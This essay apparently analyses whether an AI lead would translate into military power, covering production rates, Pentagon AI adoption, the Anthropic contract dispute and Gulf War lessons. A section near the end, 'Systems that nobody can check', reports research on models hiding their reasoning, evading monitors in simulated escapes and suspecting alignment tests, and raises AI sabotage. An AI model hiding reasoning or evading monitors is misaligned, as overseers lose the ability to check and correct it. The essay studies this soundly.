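Raw materials are probably the easiest physical input to find. Mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's tables, so even a large rise in its cost would hardly slow growth. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that avoided fossil fuels would need solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, which at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

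This suggests there is enough material in the ground, but a country at war also has to obtain it. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets in drone motors and missile guidance. AI might help find substitutes. Pruet and colleagues mention current work on this, and note that the Haber-Bosch process made Germany less dependent on natural saltpetre for explosives. But a substitute needs its own factories, which take time to build.

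Explosives are an example of a shortage that better designs would not fix. Chemists have known how to make TNT for well over a century, but the US Army lacked a plant. It ordered one in 2024, nearly forty years after the country had stopped making TNT, and planned to finish it in 2028.

Machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, limit how fast a country can build everything else, including more machine tools. Binder expects them to be in short supply at the start, with investors bidding against each other for machinery and construction workers. Chips are a small enough share of costs that even a tenfold rise in their price would not affect the long-run growth rate. But the most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, so a war there could make them unavailable at any price.

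Some jobs may also resist automation. Binder argues that this matters less than it seems, because workers replaced by robots can move to the remaining jobs. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. The argument is sensible for work that people can learn quickly, and AI could teach them.

### What factories make now

Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and aims for 20 million, according to President Zelensky in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). In December 2023 his target was one million. Measured from that target, output has grown tenfold in about two and a half years, doubling every nine months, which is faster than Binder's robot economy. A single product can grow this way because it draws workers and parts from elsewhere, including motors and batteries from China, but a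 whole economy cannot.

Most of these drones are small and fly short distances. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day and plans to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). The current rate is about 9,000 a month, close to the 10,000 drones a month that Ukrainian military intelligence attributes to Russia in NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026). Russia's order for 2026 exceeds 100,000 drones, according to Katola's *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (2026). Ukrainian intelligence sees the order as an attempt to exhaust Ukraine's air defences.

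NV's October figure for Russian ballistic missile production is 110 a month, while Safronov (2026), in *Russia Produces About 144 Ballistic Missiles a Month*, reports a higher Ukrainian estimate from November. Producing 144 a month works out to exactly one missile every five hours for 30 days, so the estimate may be a rounded rate rather than a count. All these figures for Russia come from Ukraine, which has an interest in making the threat look large but also every reason to track it carefully.

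Production totals can hide poor quality. h.ua reports that Russia has suspended production of its Kinzhal missile because of accuracy problems, and that factories have had to take back defective batches of Kh-101 cruise missiles. AI could plausibly improve inspection and process control soon, without robots, and this would raise the number of missiles that work.

American production of advanced weapons is much smaller. Lockheed Martin delivered 620 of its newest Patriot interceptors in 2025, while Russia would make 1,320 ballistic missiles a year at a rate of 110 a month. In January 2026 the company and the Pentagon agreed to raise output to 2,000 a year over seven years, which means doubling it about every four years. If AI could cut that doubling time to Ukraine's nine months, it would matter more to the defence of Europe or Taiwan than most new designs.

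Production can also survive a war with a far stronger opponent. Iran can still make up to 50 ballistic missiles a month after the American and Israeli strikes of 2026, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Iran Can Produce Up to 50 Ballistic Missiles a Month* (Safronov, 2026). It has also kept at least 1,700 missiles.

China's clearest advantage is in shipbuilding. The US Office of Naval Intelligence estimated in 2023 that Chinese shipyards could build about 23 million tons of shipping a year and American yards less than 100,000, a ratio of over 200 to one. Most of the Chinese capacity is for merchant ships, so the gap in warships is far smaller. But merchant yards have the docks, cranes and steelworkers that a navy would need to replace its losses in a long war.

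### Behind in AI, ahead in manufacturing

Davidson and MacAskill discuss in *When will AI transform the physical world?* whether authoritarian states might lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance. China is the obvious candidate. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be decisive, but he writes in *Situational Awareness* that China is better than the United States at building things. In the decade before 2024, China added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity hardly grew.

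If both states go through the same industrial expansion but one starts $L$ years earlier, its head start multiplies its relative output by $2^{L/d}$, where $d$ is the doubling time in years. In Binder's example, a two-year head start with yearly doubling gives the leader four times the follower's production. That assumes the two states started with equal industry. If the follower began with four times as much, the leader would only match its output.

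| Head start | Doubling every year | Doubling every 20 months | Doubling every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 years | 4 times | 2.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 years | 8 times | 3.5 times | 1.7 times |

Pimpale puts the current American lead in AI at seven months. At any of these rates, that is too short for the United States to outproduce a rival with twice the industry. A three-year lead would be enough if output doubled every year or every 20 months, but not if it doubled every four years, which seems more likely early in the transition. So a state that is months behind in AI could probably offset the lead by manufacturing more, at least for the first several years. If it is three years behind when yearly doubling begins, the leader will soon outproduce it despite its larger industry.

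The leader's weapons might be so much better that quantity matters little. But the follower needs only AI good enough to run a factory, and it might buy, copy or steal that well before it could build superintelligence. Pimpale also expects slower AI progress to favour China, because industrial capacity helps a country build chips and power data centres.

### Computing capacity as a military resource

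If AI does the research, plans the operations and runs the factories, its chips become a military resource, much like oil or steel. A government can also switch them between uses quickly, so the same data centre could search for software flaws in the morning and redesign a drone in the afternoon.

Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States had more than five million AI chips in February 2026. In a day, these chips could produce several times as much text as all the books ever written. But they admit that this output had not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because AI was not capable enough or because nobody had found the right way to use it. They leave open whether a country with ten times its adversary's computing capacity would make discoveries decisively faster. It probably would not for weapons that depend on physical tests, because of the same factors that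 limit research in general.

Counting chips is a crude measure, so Pruet and colleagues propose two others. National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can keep producing AI output of a given quality ("inference" means running a trained model). The quality condition is essential because a million answers from a weak model may be worth less than one from a strong model. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between a government's decision to use computing capacity for a national purpose and that capacity coming online.

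The second measure could matter more in a short crisis. One state might need six months to bring five million chips into military service, while its rival has one million ready at once. The rival would have done more military computing in total until seven and a half months into the crisis. The United States has enormous computing capacity, but most of it belongs to private companies with their own customers. To use it for secret work, the government would have to arrange access, security and connections to military networks, and it could do much of that in advance.

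The benefits of more computing capacity may also come in jumps. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a military trap, such as a change to supply routes that looks attractive but turns out badly several decisions later. An AI that can plan only five decisions ahead will fall into a trap that takes effect on the sixth, however well it handles the first five. An opponent with enough extra computing capacity to plan six ahead can set such traps. Real wars are much less predictable than chess, so errors in the early steps of a plan may make the later steps worthless, but the example shows how a modest advantage in computing could occasionally have a large effect.

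## The delay before armed forces can use new AI

A US official with a paid subscription to Anthropic's Claude could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports the official's explanation that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, could not connect to other programs or work inside an email inbox. Both computers were in the country with the world's best AI, so the twelvefold difference came from what the government had managed to approve and install, not from which country was ahead.

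That is one person's impression of office work. For weapons and war plans, the fielding delay can last years.

### Getting a model onto government computers

Before a frontier model can affect a battle, the government has to agree a contract with the company that owns it, and security officials have to approve the model. Technicians then install it on classified networks and connect it to military data. After that, someone has to test it, link it to sensors and weapons, train people to use it and rewrite the doctrine for how units fight.

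In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put the latest models into use within 30 days of their public release. The order is part of the Department of War (2026) AI strategy, which also sets up a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* notes that this was the third such strategy in about four years, and contrasts the 30-day deadline with the 18 months Microsoft took to make GPT-4 available on a top-secret cloud.

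Microsoft spent 18 months building the isolated system, according to Business Insider. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and the system went live in May 2024, a delay of about 14 months, so the work must have started before the release. The intelligence agencies still had to test and approve the system after it went live.

Later models have arrived faster, at least on GenAI.mil, which handles sensitive but unclassified work. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million staff had used the portal, and about 500,000 used it nearly every day. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former official called preparing a model for the portal "arduous". One agency builds a separate environment for the model, while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could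 get in or the model could get out.

The two shortest delays in the table come from Google, which has an interest in looking fast. One of its executives gave the eight-week figure in Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026), and the same-day figure comes from AFCEA's *GenAI.mil*, an article that Google sponsored.

| What the government was waiting for | Delay | Source |
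|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash on GenAI.mil | None (same day as public release) | AFCEA |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro on GenAI.mil | 8 weeks after commercial customers | Nextgov |
| First ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | 6 to 7 months after work began | Nextgov |
| Grok on GenAI.mil | Nearly 9 months after the agreement | Nextgov, Harper |
| GPT-4 on an isolated intelligence network | 18 months of work, or about 14 months from public release | Business Insider |

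A supplier with approved infrastructure can deliver a new version of its AI almost at once, while a new supplier needs half a year or more. If an existing supplier built the first superintelligence, the Pentagon could probably have it on office computers within days, provided there were enough chips to run it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Harper's conference audience that a shortage of computing capacity scares him.

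A newly added supplier may also provide a model that isn't its latest. When ChatGPT became available on the portal on 31 August, users got GPT-5.4 Terra, although OpenAI's latest version was 5.6, according to DefenseScoop.

### From office software to a way of fighting

Most of what people do on GenAI.mil is paperwork. In The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described the task as catching up with "what's basic in the commercial world". OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they don't want to use the portal's models for combat. Writing job descriptions faster makes an army more efficient but doesn't change how it fights. NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* reports that the Pentagon announced a separate effort in May to put commercial models on classified networks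 for operational work, such as helping commanders make decisions.

Those models need military data, which has been hard to get for years. The Pentagon told its components to catalogue their data in May 2021, and Hegseth was still ordering them to hand over the catalogues in January 2026. He also gave anyone who refuses a data request seven days to justify the refusal, which may work better than the catalogue orders.

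Hegseth's strategy named seven flagship projects, including drone swarms and AI agents for planning campaigns, and required first demonstrations by July. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), the department missed that deadline and had not commented on the projects' status by mid-August.

Linking a model to weapons and sensors is also difficult because the enemy will try to cut its connection to the data centre. The Cipher Brief reports that OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon reach the company's models only through the cloud, which rules out building them into equipment that troops carry. A superintelligence would probably also have to run in data centres at first, since the most capable models need many chips. It could write smaller programs for drones and missiles, but engineers would have to test and install each one separately.

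New hardware takes longest. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that major weapons programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. That time includes the design and testing that AI might speed up, so adding it to the research times would count design and testing twice.

The Pentagon has a faster acquisition route that is meant to take five years. But of the 40 programmes on this route that GAO examined between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technology. Some programmes have ended without producing anything fit to field. In a separate review of waste, GAO reports that the Army has tried three times in eight years to give soldiers augmented-reality headgear, and that no attempt has yet delivered an operational capability.

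### Maven, from 2017 to the war with Iran

The best-documented case of AI entering military service is Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to find possible targets in drone video that its analysts had no time to watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts how the data company Palantir replaced Google and built the Maven Smart System. The system puts satellite images, drone video, radar and written reports on one map, marks possible targets, and suggests which aircraft or weapon could strike each one. The user can then order the strike.

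Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Maven's founding director, recalls that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. This hundredfold reduction in staff took six or seven years to achieve.

Language models entered military service much faster. Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring Claude to classified networks. According to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations that year. This was possible because the map, the data feeds and the trained users already existed. It is probably the best guide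 to how a superintelligence would enter service, and it suggests that adoption would be slow except where a working system is ready to receive it.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before the system existed. But Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, called the attack nearly "double the scale" of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war (Bloomberg Government, *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations*, 2026).

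If Cooper is right, American forces could hit around 500 targets in a day in 2003, without Maven. In that case, the tenfold figure may describe how many targets a staff of a given size can handle, but it can't describe the most that American forces could strike. Planners can also spend months preparing an opening attack, and the number of aircraft and missiles limits its size however fast they choose targets. Over the whole 38-day campaign, American forces struck 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day.

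Jones, a lecturer on war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that the strikes would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" in that form without AI. This seems plausible for the speed of the campaign and the small staff it needed, but the evidence is weaker for its scale.

The war also sped up adoption. Peak daily use of language models in Maven rose about 45-fold, according to figures a Pentagon spokesperson gave Breaking Defense for *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. On 9 March, during the war, the Pentagon's deputy head ordered that Maven become a permanent budgeted programme, nine years after it began. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that by September all the combatant commands were using it and officials were looking for a better way to plan operations over 90 days. An earlier Defense One article (2026) had criticised Maven's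 use for putting tactics ahead of strategy, since finding targets faster does not show which of them would help win the war.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, a strike killed at least 175 people at a school in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard base. About 120 of the dead were children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

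Outdated intelligence has caused deadly mistakes in earlier wars, and a staff without AI could have made this one. AI could have contributed by leaving people too little time to notice the error. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people can check targets at once. Checking each target for ten minutes would have taken about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. So the pace did not rule out a human check, though ten minutes may not be enough to discover that a file is out of date. People may also check less carefully when software gives them a confident, well-ordered list, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns of trading human consideration for speed. Without the Pentagon's findings, it is hard to say how much these factors mattered in Minab.

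### A dispute over terms of use

Hegseth's January strategy also required officials to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth demanded that the company accept the new wording by the 27th, and on the 26th it refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 3 March he declared that using Claude in Pentagon systems was a supply chain risk. Three days later, while American forces were using Claude in Maven against Iran, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

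The 180 days ran out on 2 September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, nearly seven months after the order. Maven had switched months earlier. Michael had said in the spring that he could not simply turn on other models, because classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on". He now said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it.

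The government's supporters think the delay is worth accepting for a dependable supply. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. But Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told The Cipher Brief that treating companies like Anthropic as supply chain risks is "a strategic gift to Beijing".

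The courts have also divided. A federal court in California set aside one designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld another in September by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) expects it to agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

The dispute has caused the Pentagon extra work more than lost capability, because OpenAI, Google and others had models of similar quality. Michael says that Maven's users prefer the newer versions of ChatGPT. A similar dispute would be far more serious if only one company had superintelligence, because that company would have the AI lead before the state did. A government could try to compel the company to cooperate, but a seven-month dispute would use up most of a short lead.

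### Why the inventor may not benefit most

The political scientist Michael Horowitz offers a general explanation for such delays in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that an innovation spreads more slowly the more money it takes and the more an armed force must reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers required a great deal of both, so few navies mastered them. These requirements delay the first state to adopt an innovation, but they also make it harder for rivals to catch up.

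Training a frontier model is very expensive, but running a copied or stolen one costs much less, and adopting AI could require armed forces to reorganise more than any earlier weapon did. On this theory, that combination favours flexible armed forces over rich ones.

Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's office for long-term assessments for decades, held that technology makes a military revolution possible, but that the revolution happens only when armed forces develop new ways of operating and, often, new organisations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of the American and Japanese navies. Both had advanced carriers and aircraft, and CSET credits the American advantage to how the US Navy organised and used them. The US Navy commissioned its first carrier in 1922 and was still building its fleet around battleships when the Second World War began, so the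 change of doctrine took about twenty years. CSET also judged AI unlikely to reshape warfare soon, but its essay predates today's models.

In *Engines of Power* (2021), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology such as electricity affects armed forces broadly but late, and that much of its effect comes indirectly, through a more productive economy. States with a strong civilian industry in the technology benefit most. This suggests that a country that confines superintelligence to a secret government project might gain less from it than one whose factories, hospitals and software companies all use it.

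Horowitz and the defence analyst Lauren Kahn concluded in 2025 that policymakers should pay more attention to adoption and less to racing for AGI. Kane and Chaudhry, like Mitre, think that adoption matters more than being first. The Cipher Brief makes the strongest claim, calling a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" militarily because armed forces take years to absorb AI. That is reasonable for uses of AI that need new units or new hardware, but too strong in general, since Claude was integrated into Maven in well under a year.

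### Could AI shorten the delay?

All these theories rest on cases in which people adopted the technology. A superintelligence could do much of that work itself, such as writing the software that connects systems, preparing security documents, and running thousands of simulated battles to work out new tactics. There are early signs of this. Congressional testimony described in SecureWorld (2026) credits GenAI.mil with helping an Army corps write a complete exercise order in six weeks, which normally takes a larger staff six to nine months.

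Procurement is mostly paperwork, so it should benefit too. An opinion piece in TechInformed predicts that AI could draft a complete request for bids in hours instead of months, and mentions small trials in which language models drafted requirements and scored proposals. But faster drafting would not remove the other reasons a programme can take 12 years, such as immature technology, test failures and waiting for Congress to provide money.

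The strongest reason to expect shorter delays is that machines don't need to be retrained the way people do. The US Navy took two decades to learn carrier warfare because thousands of officers had to change their habits and careers. A software update could give a fleet of drones a new doctrine overnight. The more of its force a state has automated, the less the history of slow adoption applies to it, although it would first have to build the automated force.

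Many of the remaining obstacles are rules, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can already waive most of them. A delay of weeks seems achievable within a few years for decision support and planning on systems like Maven. The delay for new kinds of weapons would probably still be years, though far fewer than 12.

### Systems that nobody can check

A government can waive a test, but it then has to use a system whose faults it does not know. Hegseth's strategy accepts this, stating that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its makers intend. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for reliable and controllable AI while requiring new models within about a month. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum makes no office responsible for checking reliability and provides no money for the work. In May the Pentagon increased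 the number of approved suppliers of frontier models on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in testers.

They add that deploying a model too quickly can backfire, because troops learn not to trust a model whose faults nobody has identified, and work around it even though it is officially in service.

Testing may become harder as models improve. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, the models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it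 might be in an alignment test.

That last figure is a serious problem for a general who wants proof that a system is safe to use. If a model nearly always suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour during tests is weak evidence of how it will behave in a war. A state would gain little from a superintelligence that might sabotage its plans or pursue its own goals when the state relied on it most.

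The limit matters less for designing weapons than for planning and running operations. Engineers can test a missile without trusting the AI that designed it, by checking whether it hits its target. A hidden flaw might survive the tests, but people can inspect the design and build the missile with their own tools. Nobody can test a war plan in the same way before the war, and an AI that runs networks or commands drones acts too fast for people to check each decision. So a cautious state might get better weapons from superintelligence years before it let the same AI command them. A reckless state would hand over command sooner, and would risk causing a disaster by doing so.

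### American and Chinese routes

China tries to avoid a gap between civilian technology and military use by planning for both together, a policy called military-civil fusion. The state directs universities, laboratories and companies towards military needs and makes it easier for civilian firms to win defence contracts. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* cites a CSET study of 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese armed forces awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and defence institutes dominated, but the number of smaller, non-traditional suppliers was growing.

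The American approach relies on private companies, which are free to refuse to work with the military. The Pentagon uses competition, a few flagship projects and pressure from the top to spread the results through a department whose parts often resist. The institute thinks this approach could help the United States overtake China by learning faster. But it warns that sharing data more widely gives spies more to steal, and that the plan will produce only isolated successes if the Pentagon can't make its own offices comply.

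A Chinese company would find it much harder than Anthropic did to refuse its government's terms. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that firms such as Alibaba and Tencent work under close government oversight and legal obligations. This probably removes one source of delay for China's armed forces. The Cipher Brief infers that China could put its technology sector to military use "tomorrow", while the United States "has to pass a bill first". However, the US military's own AI platform, GenAI.mil, reached a million users within a month of launching.

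TechInformed compares the American average of almost 12 years with Chinese development cycles of 18 to 24 months. The comparison is unfair because the American figure covers whole programmes for the most expensive weapons, while a Chinese cycle may be a single upgrade. American upgrades can also be fast, as the Gemini releases show.

There is also far more public evidence of American delay than of Chinese delay, because GAO publishes the Pentagon's failures every year and no Chinese auditor does the same. Contract notices show what the Chinese armed forces bought, but not whether units use it well. China has not fought a major war since 1979, whereas American forces have just spent 38 days using AI against a real opponent and finding out where it failed. China may well be faster at moving a civilian model into a military office, but it is much less certain that it would be faster at turning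 superintelligence into a different way of fighting. A lead of only a few months could depend on which country does that faster.

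## What a technological lead does on the battlefield

In February 1991 a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in about 100 hours of ground fighting. Leopold Aschenbrenner uses this war to show what superintelligence could do for a state once its new weapons are in service. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and ample time to dig in. By Aschenbrenner's account, the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery but was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and through dust. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

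*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) counts 240 dead among the 795,000 coalition troops in the Gulf War, or fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, also a famously one-sided victory, was more than ten times as high. The best published forecast of coalition casualties before the Gulf War was off by a factor of three, and most were too high by a factor of more than ten. Most professionals in 1990 wrongly doubted that a technological lead could produce a rout, which is a reason to take the possibility seriously now.

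### Why the coalition lost so few people

Biddle argues that technology was necessary for this result but not sufficient. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived six weeks of bombing. At least 600 of them were in units that fought back, whereas the entire German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. Better American tanks don't explain the result. The US Marines fought mainly in 1960s tanks without thermal sights, yet they lost fewer of these than the Army lost of its newest model.

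The other necessary cause was Iraqi error. The Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles were visible from thousands of metres away, and American shells went through both the sand and the tank behind it. The Guard laid almost no mines and made little use of its artillery, and its forward observers failed to warn of the attack. At the battle of 73 Easting, many Iraqi crews apparently took the first explosions for an air raid and ran from their tanks to the shelters. A troop of 21 American armoured vehicles led by Captain H. R. McMaster hit 69 Iraqi ones in about 40 minutes. In the whole battle the Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire.

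In Biddle's theory, better weapons make mistakes more dangerous. A badly hidden position is a minor problem against infantry whose machine guns reach 100 metres, but it is fatal against a tank that can hit with its first shot at 3,000 metres. The same technology is much less effective against a well-prepared position, because thermal sights cannot see a tank below ground level and enough solid earth stops any tank shell. Biddle concludes that without the Iraqi mistakes, coalition casualties would probably have reached or exceeded the pre-war forecasts.

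Biddle also corrects one of Aschenbrenner's premises by noting that the coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis in the theatre as a whole. This weakens the analogy less than it might seem to, because in several of the main battles the two sides were about equal in strength and the Americans still won with hardly any losses.

The two readings lead to opposite predictions for a war between great powers. If technology was the main reason the coalition routed Iraq, a state with a similar lead could rout China or the United States. If Biddle is right, an enemy that digs in, spreads out and posts reliable lookouts would inflict heavy losses on that state whenever it advanced. Another political scientist, Daryl Press, replied to Biddle that either the technology or the gap in skill would have been enough by itself, which would strengthen Aschenbrenner's analogy.

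The closest thing to a test is the series of mock battles at the US Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert. Biddle reports that in hundreds of these battles, units with the newest American tanks nearly always lost to a skilled opposing force that simulated Iraq's T-72s. The opposing force knew the ground better, but the results are still evidence against the idea that a better tank is enough to win.

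Superintelligence might give the leader more skill as well as better weapons, which is the dangerous combination in Biddle's theory. It might also let the leader exploit choices that no human officer would regard as mistakes. But the rival would have AI too, and even a weaker AI could notice that a lookout has stopped answering. Biddle's theory is based on technological leads of a few decades at most, so it is a poor guide to a lead of a century, against which digging in might be useless.

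### RAND's four competitions

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), by Zachary Burdette and six colleagues at RAND, examines what would happen if AI removed human brainpower as a bottleneck in war, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. This is close to assuming superintelligence, so any limits that remain should also apply to a superintelligent army.

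#### Quantity and quality

The RAND team expects AI to favour large numbers of cheap weapons over small numbers of excellent ones. They use equations from the First World War called Lanchester's square law. Suppose side A has $A$ aircraft and side B has $B$, each of A's aircraft destroys enemies at a rate $a$, and each of B's at a rate $b$. If everyone can shoot at everyone, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aA,$$

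and side A wins if $aA^2 > bB^2$. Numbers count twice because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the damage it takes over more aircraft. To cancel a ninefold advantage in quality, a force therefore needs only three times as many aircraft.

The Me 262, the German jet fighter of the Second World War, had an advantage of roughly nine to one over the American P-51 Mustang. In RAND's example, 300 fighters with the same advantage face 950 cheap drones. The fighters' strength is $9 \times 300^2 = 810{,}000$ and the drones' is $950^2 = 902{,}500$, so the drones win, with about 300 of them left.

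Larger forces used to cost more, but a large force of robotic fighters could cost less than a smaller crewed one. The RAND team estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a simple robotic fighter would, partly because the robotic fighter needs no cockpit or pilot training. At that price, 950 robotic fighters would cost as much as 202 J-20s, about a third less than 300 J-20s.

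This depends on the whole swarm being able to fight at once. If the better aircraft could pick off the drones a few at a time, for example with long-range missiles, the swarm's strength would be proportional to its numbers rather than to their square. The cheap side would then need more than 2,700 drones, which would cost nearly twice as much as the 300 J-20s. A superintelligent commander would surely try to force that kind of battle, and a superintelligent opponent would try to prevent it.

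The RAND team also suggests that nine to one is about as large a quality advantage as anyone can get over a sophisticated rival. The losses at 73 Easting were far more lopsided, but the Iraqis were not a sophisticated rival. Superintelligence might well exceed this limit, since only one historical case supports it. But under the square law, a leader whose aircraft were 100 times as lethal as its rival's would still lose to slightly more than ten times as many, provided the rival could build and launch them. The leader could build cheap drones too, so the result might depend on who has more factories.

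#### Hiding and finding

Burdette and colleagues expect armies to remain able to hide their forces, even though AI can combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals much faster than human analysts can. They describe "fog of war machines", AI systems that direct swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic, move troops when no satellite is overhead, and occasionally reveal real units to add to the confusion. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) asked in its subtitle whether deception was AI's "killer app". New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), which draws lessons from Ukraine, lists the spread of battlefield surveillance among the trends changing military deception.

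The RAND team gives two reasons why more intelligence would not settle the contest. One is that combining data from many sensors is mathematically "NP-hard", meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because people solve many NP-hard problems, such as scheduling airline crews, well enough in practice. A clever hider could try to create the hardest cases, but the finder may need only a good guess.

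The stronger reason is that no intelligence can analyse information it does not have. If a decoy and a real missile launcher look the same to every sensor overhead, a superintelligence can only guess which is which. It could design a sensor that tells them apart, but engineers would still have to build it and get it close enough. So a lead in AI would help the side doing the searching most after it had produced a lead in sensors.

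#### Central and local command

The RAND team expects mission command to survive the arrival of AI. Under this arrangement, used in today's Western armies, senior commanders set the objective and local units work out how to reach it. The team thinks it will last because front-line units and headquarters each have information the other lacks. It expects neither a single brilliant machine directing everything nor autonomous swarms that decide for themselves.

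More intelligence at either level does not close this gap, though better communications might. An army with links the enemy could not jam could centralise much further. But no army can count on such links against a capable enemy, so each drone or unit needs enough intelligence to carry on when it loses contact. This favours a state that can fit good AI onto small chips, which may not be the state with the largest data centres.

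#### Cyber offence and defence

At present a hacker needs to find only one flaw, while the defender has to protect everything. The RAND team thinks AI could shift the balance towards defence by writing software with far fewer flaws. But the AI systems guarding a network could become targets themselves, and an attacker who takes one over could gain access to everything it protects. Whether the side with the technological lead could disable an enemy's forces before defenders repair their software is a separate question that depends mostly on timing.

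The RAND team advises the US military to use AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". A rival with slightly worse AI could do the same. The advice may even suit that rival better than it suits the United States, which has spent decades buying small numbers of expensive weapons. ScienceBlog reports that the team expects the advantage may go to whoever carries out the change best, rather than whoever has the cleverest algorithm.

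### The limits of intelligence and speed

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, reaches a similar conclusion from past wars. Weisiger accepts that AGI would give a military real advantages, but argues that a competent enemy already behaves in ways that limit what intelligence and speed can achieve.

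One such behaviour is unpredictability. Suppose an attacker can strike in the north or the south, and the defender has a single reserve force. If the defender tosses a coin to decide where to put it, the attacker will run into it half the time, however clever its planners are. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. A superintelligence might find patterns in a human general's choices, but it cannot predict a fair coin. The method works only if the defender also hides the reserve, because a superintelligence might still spot it after it has moved.

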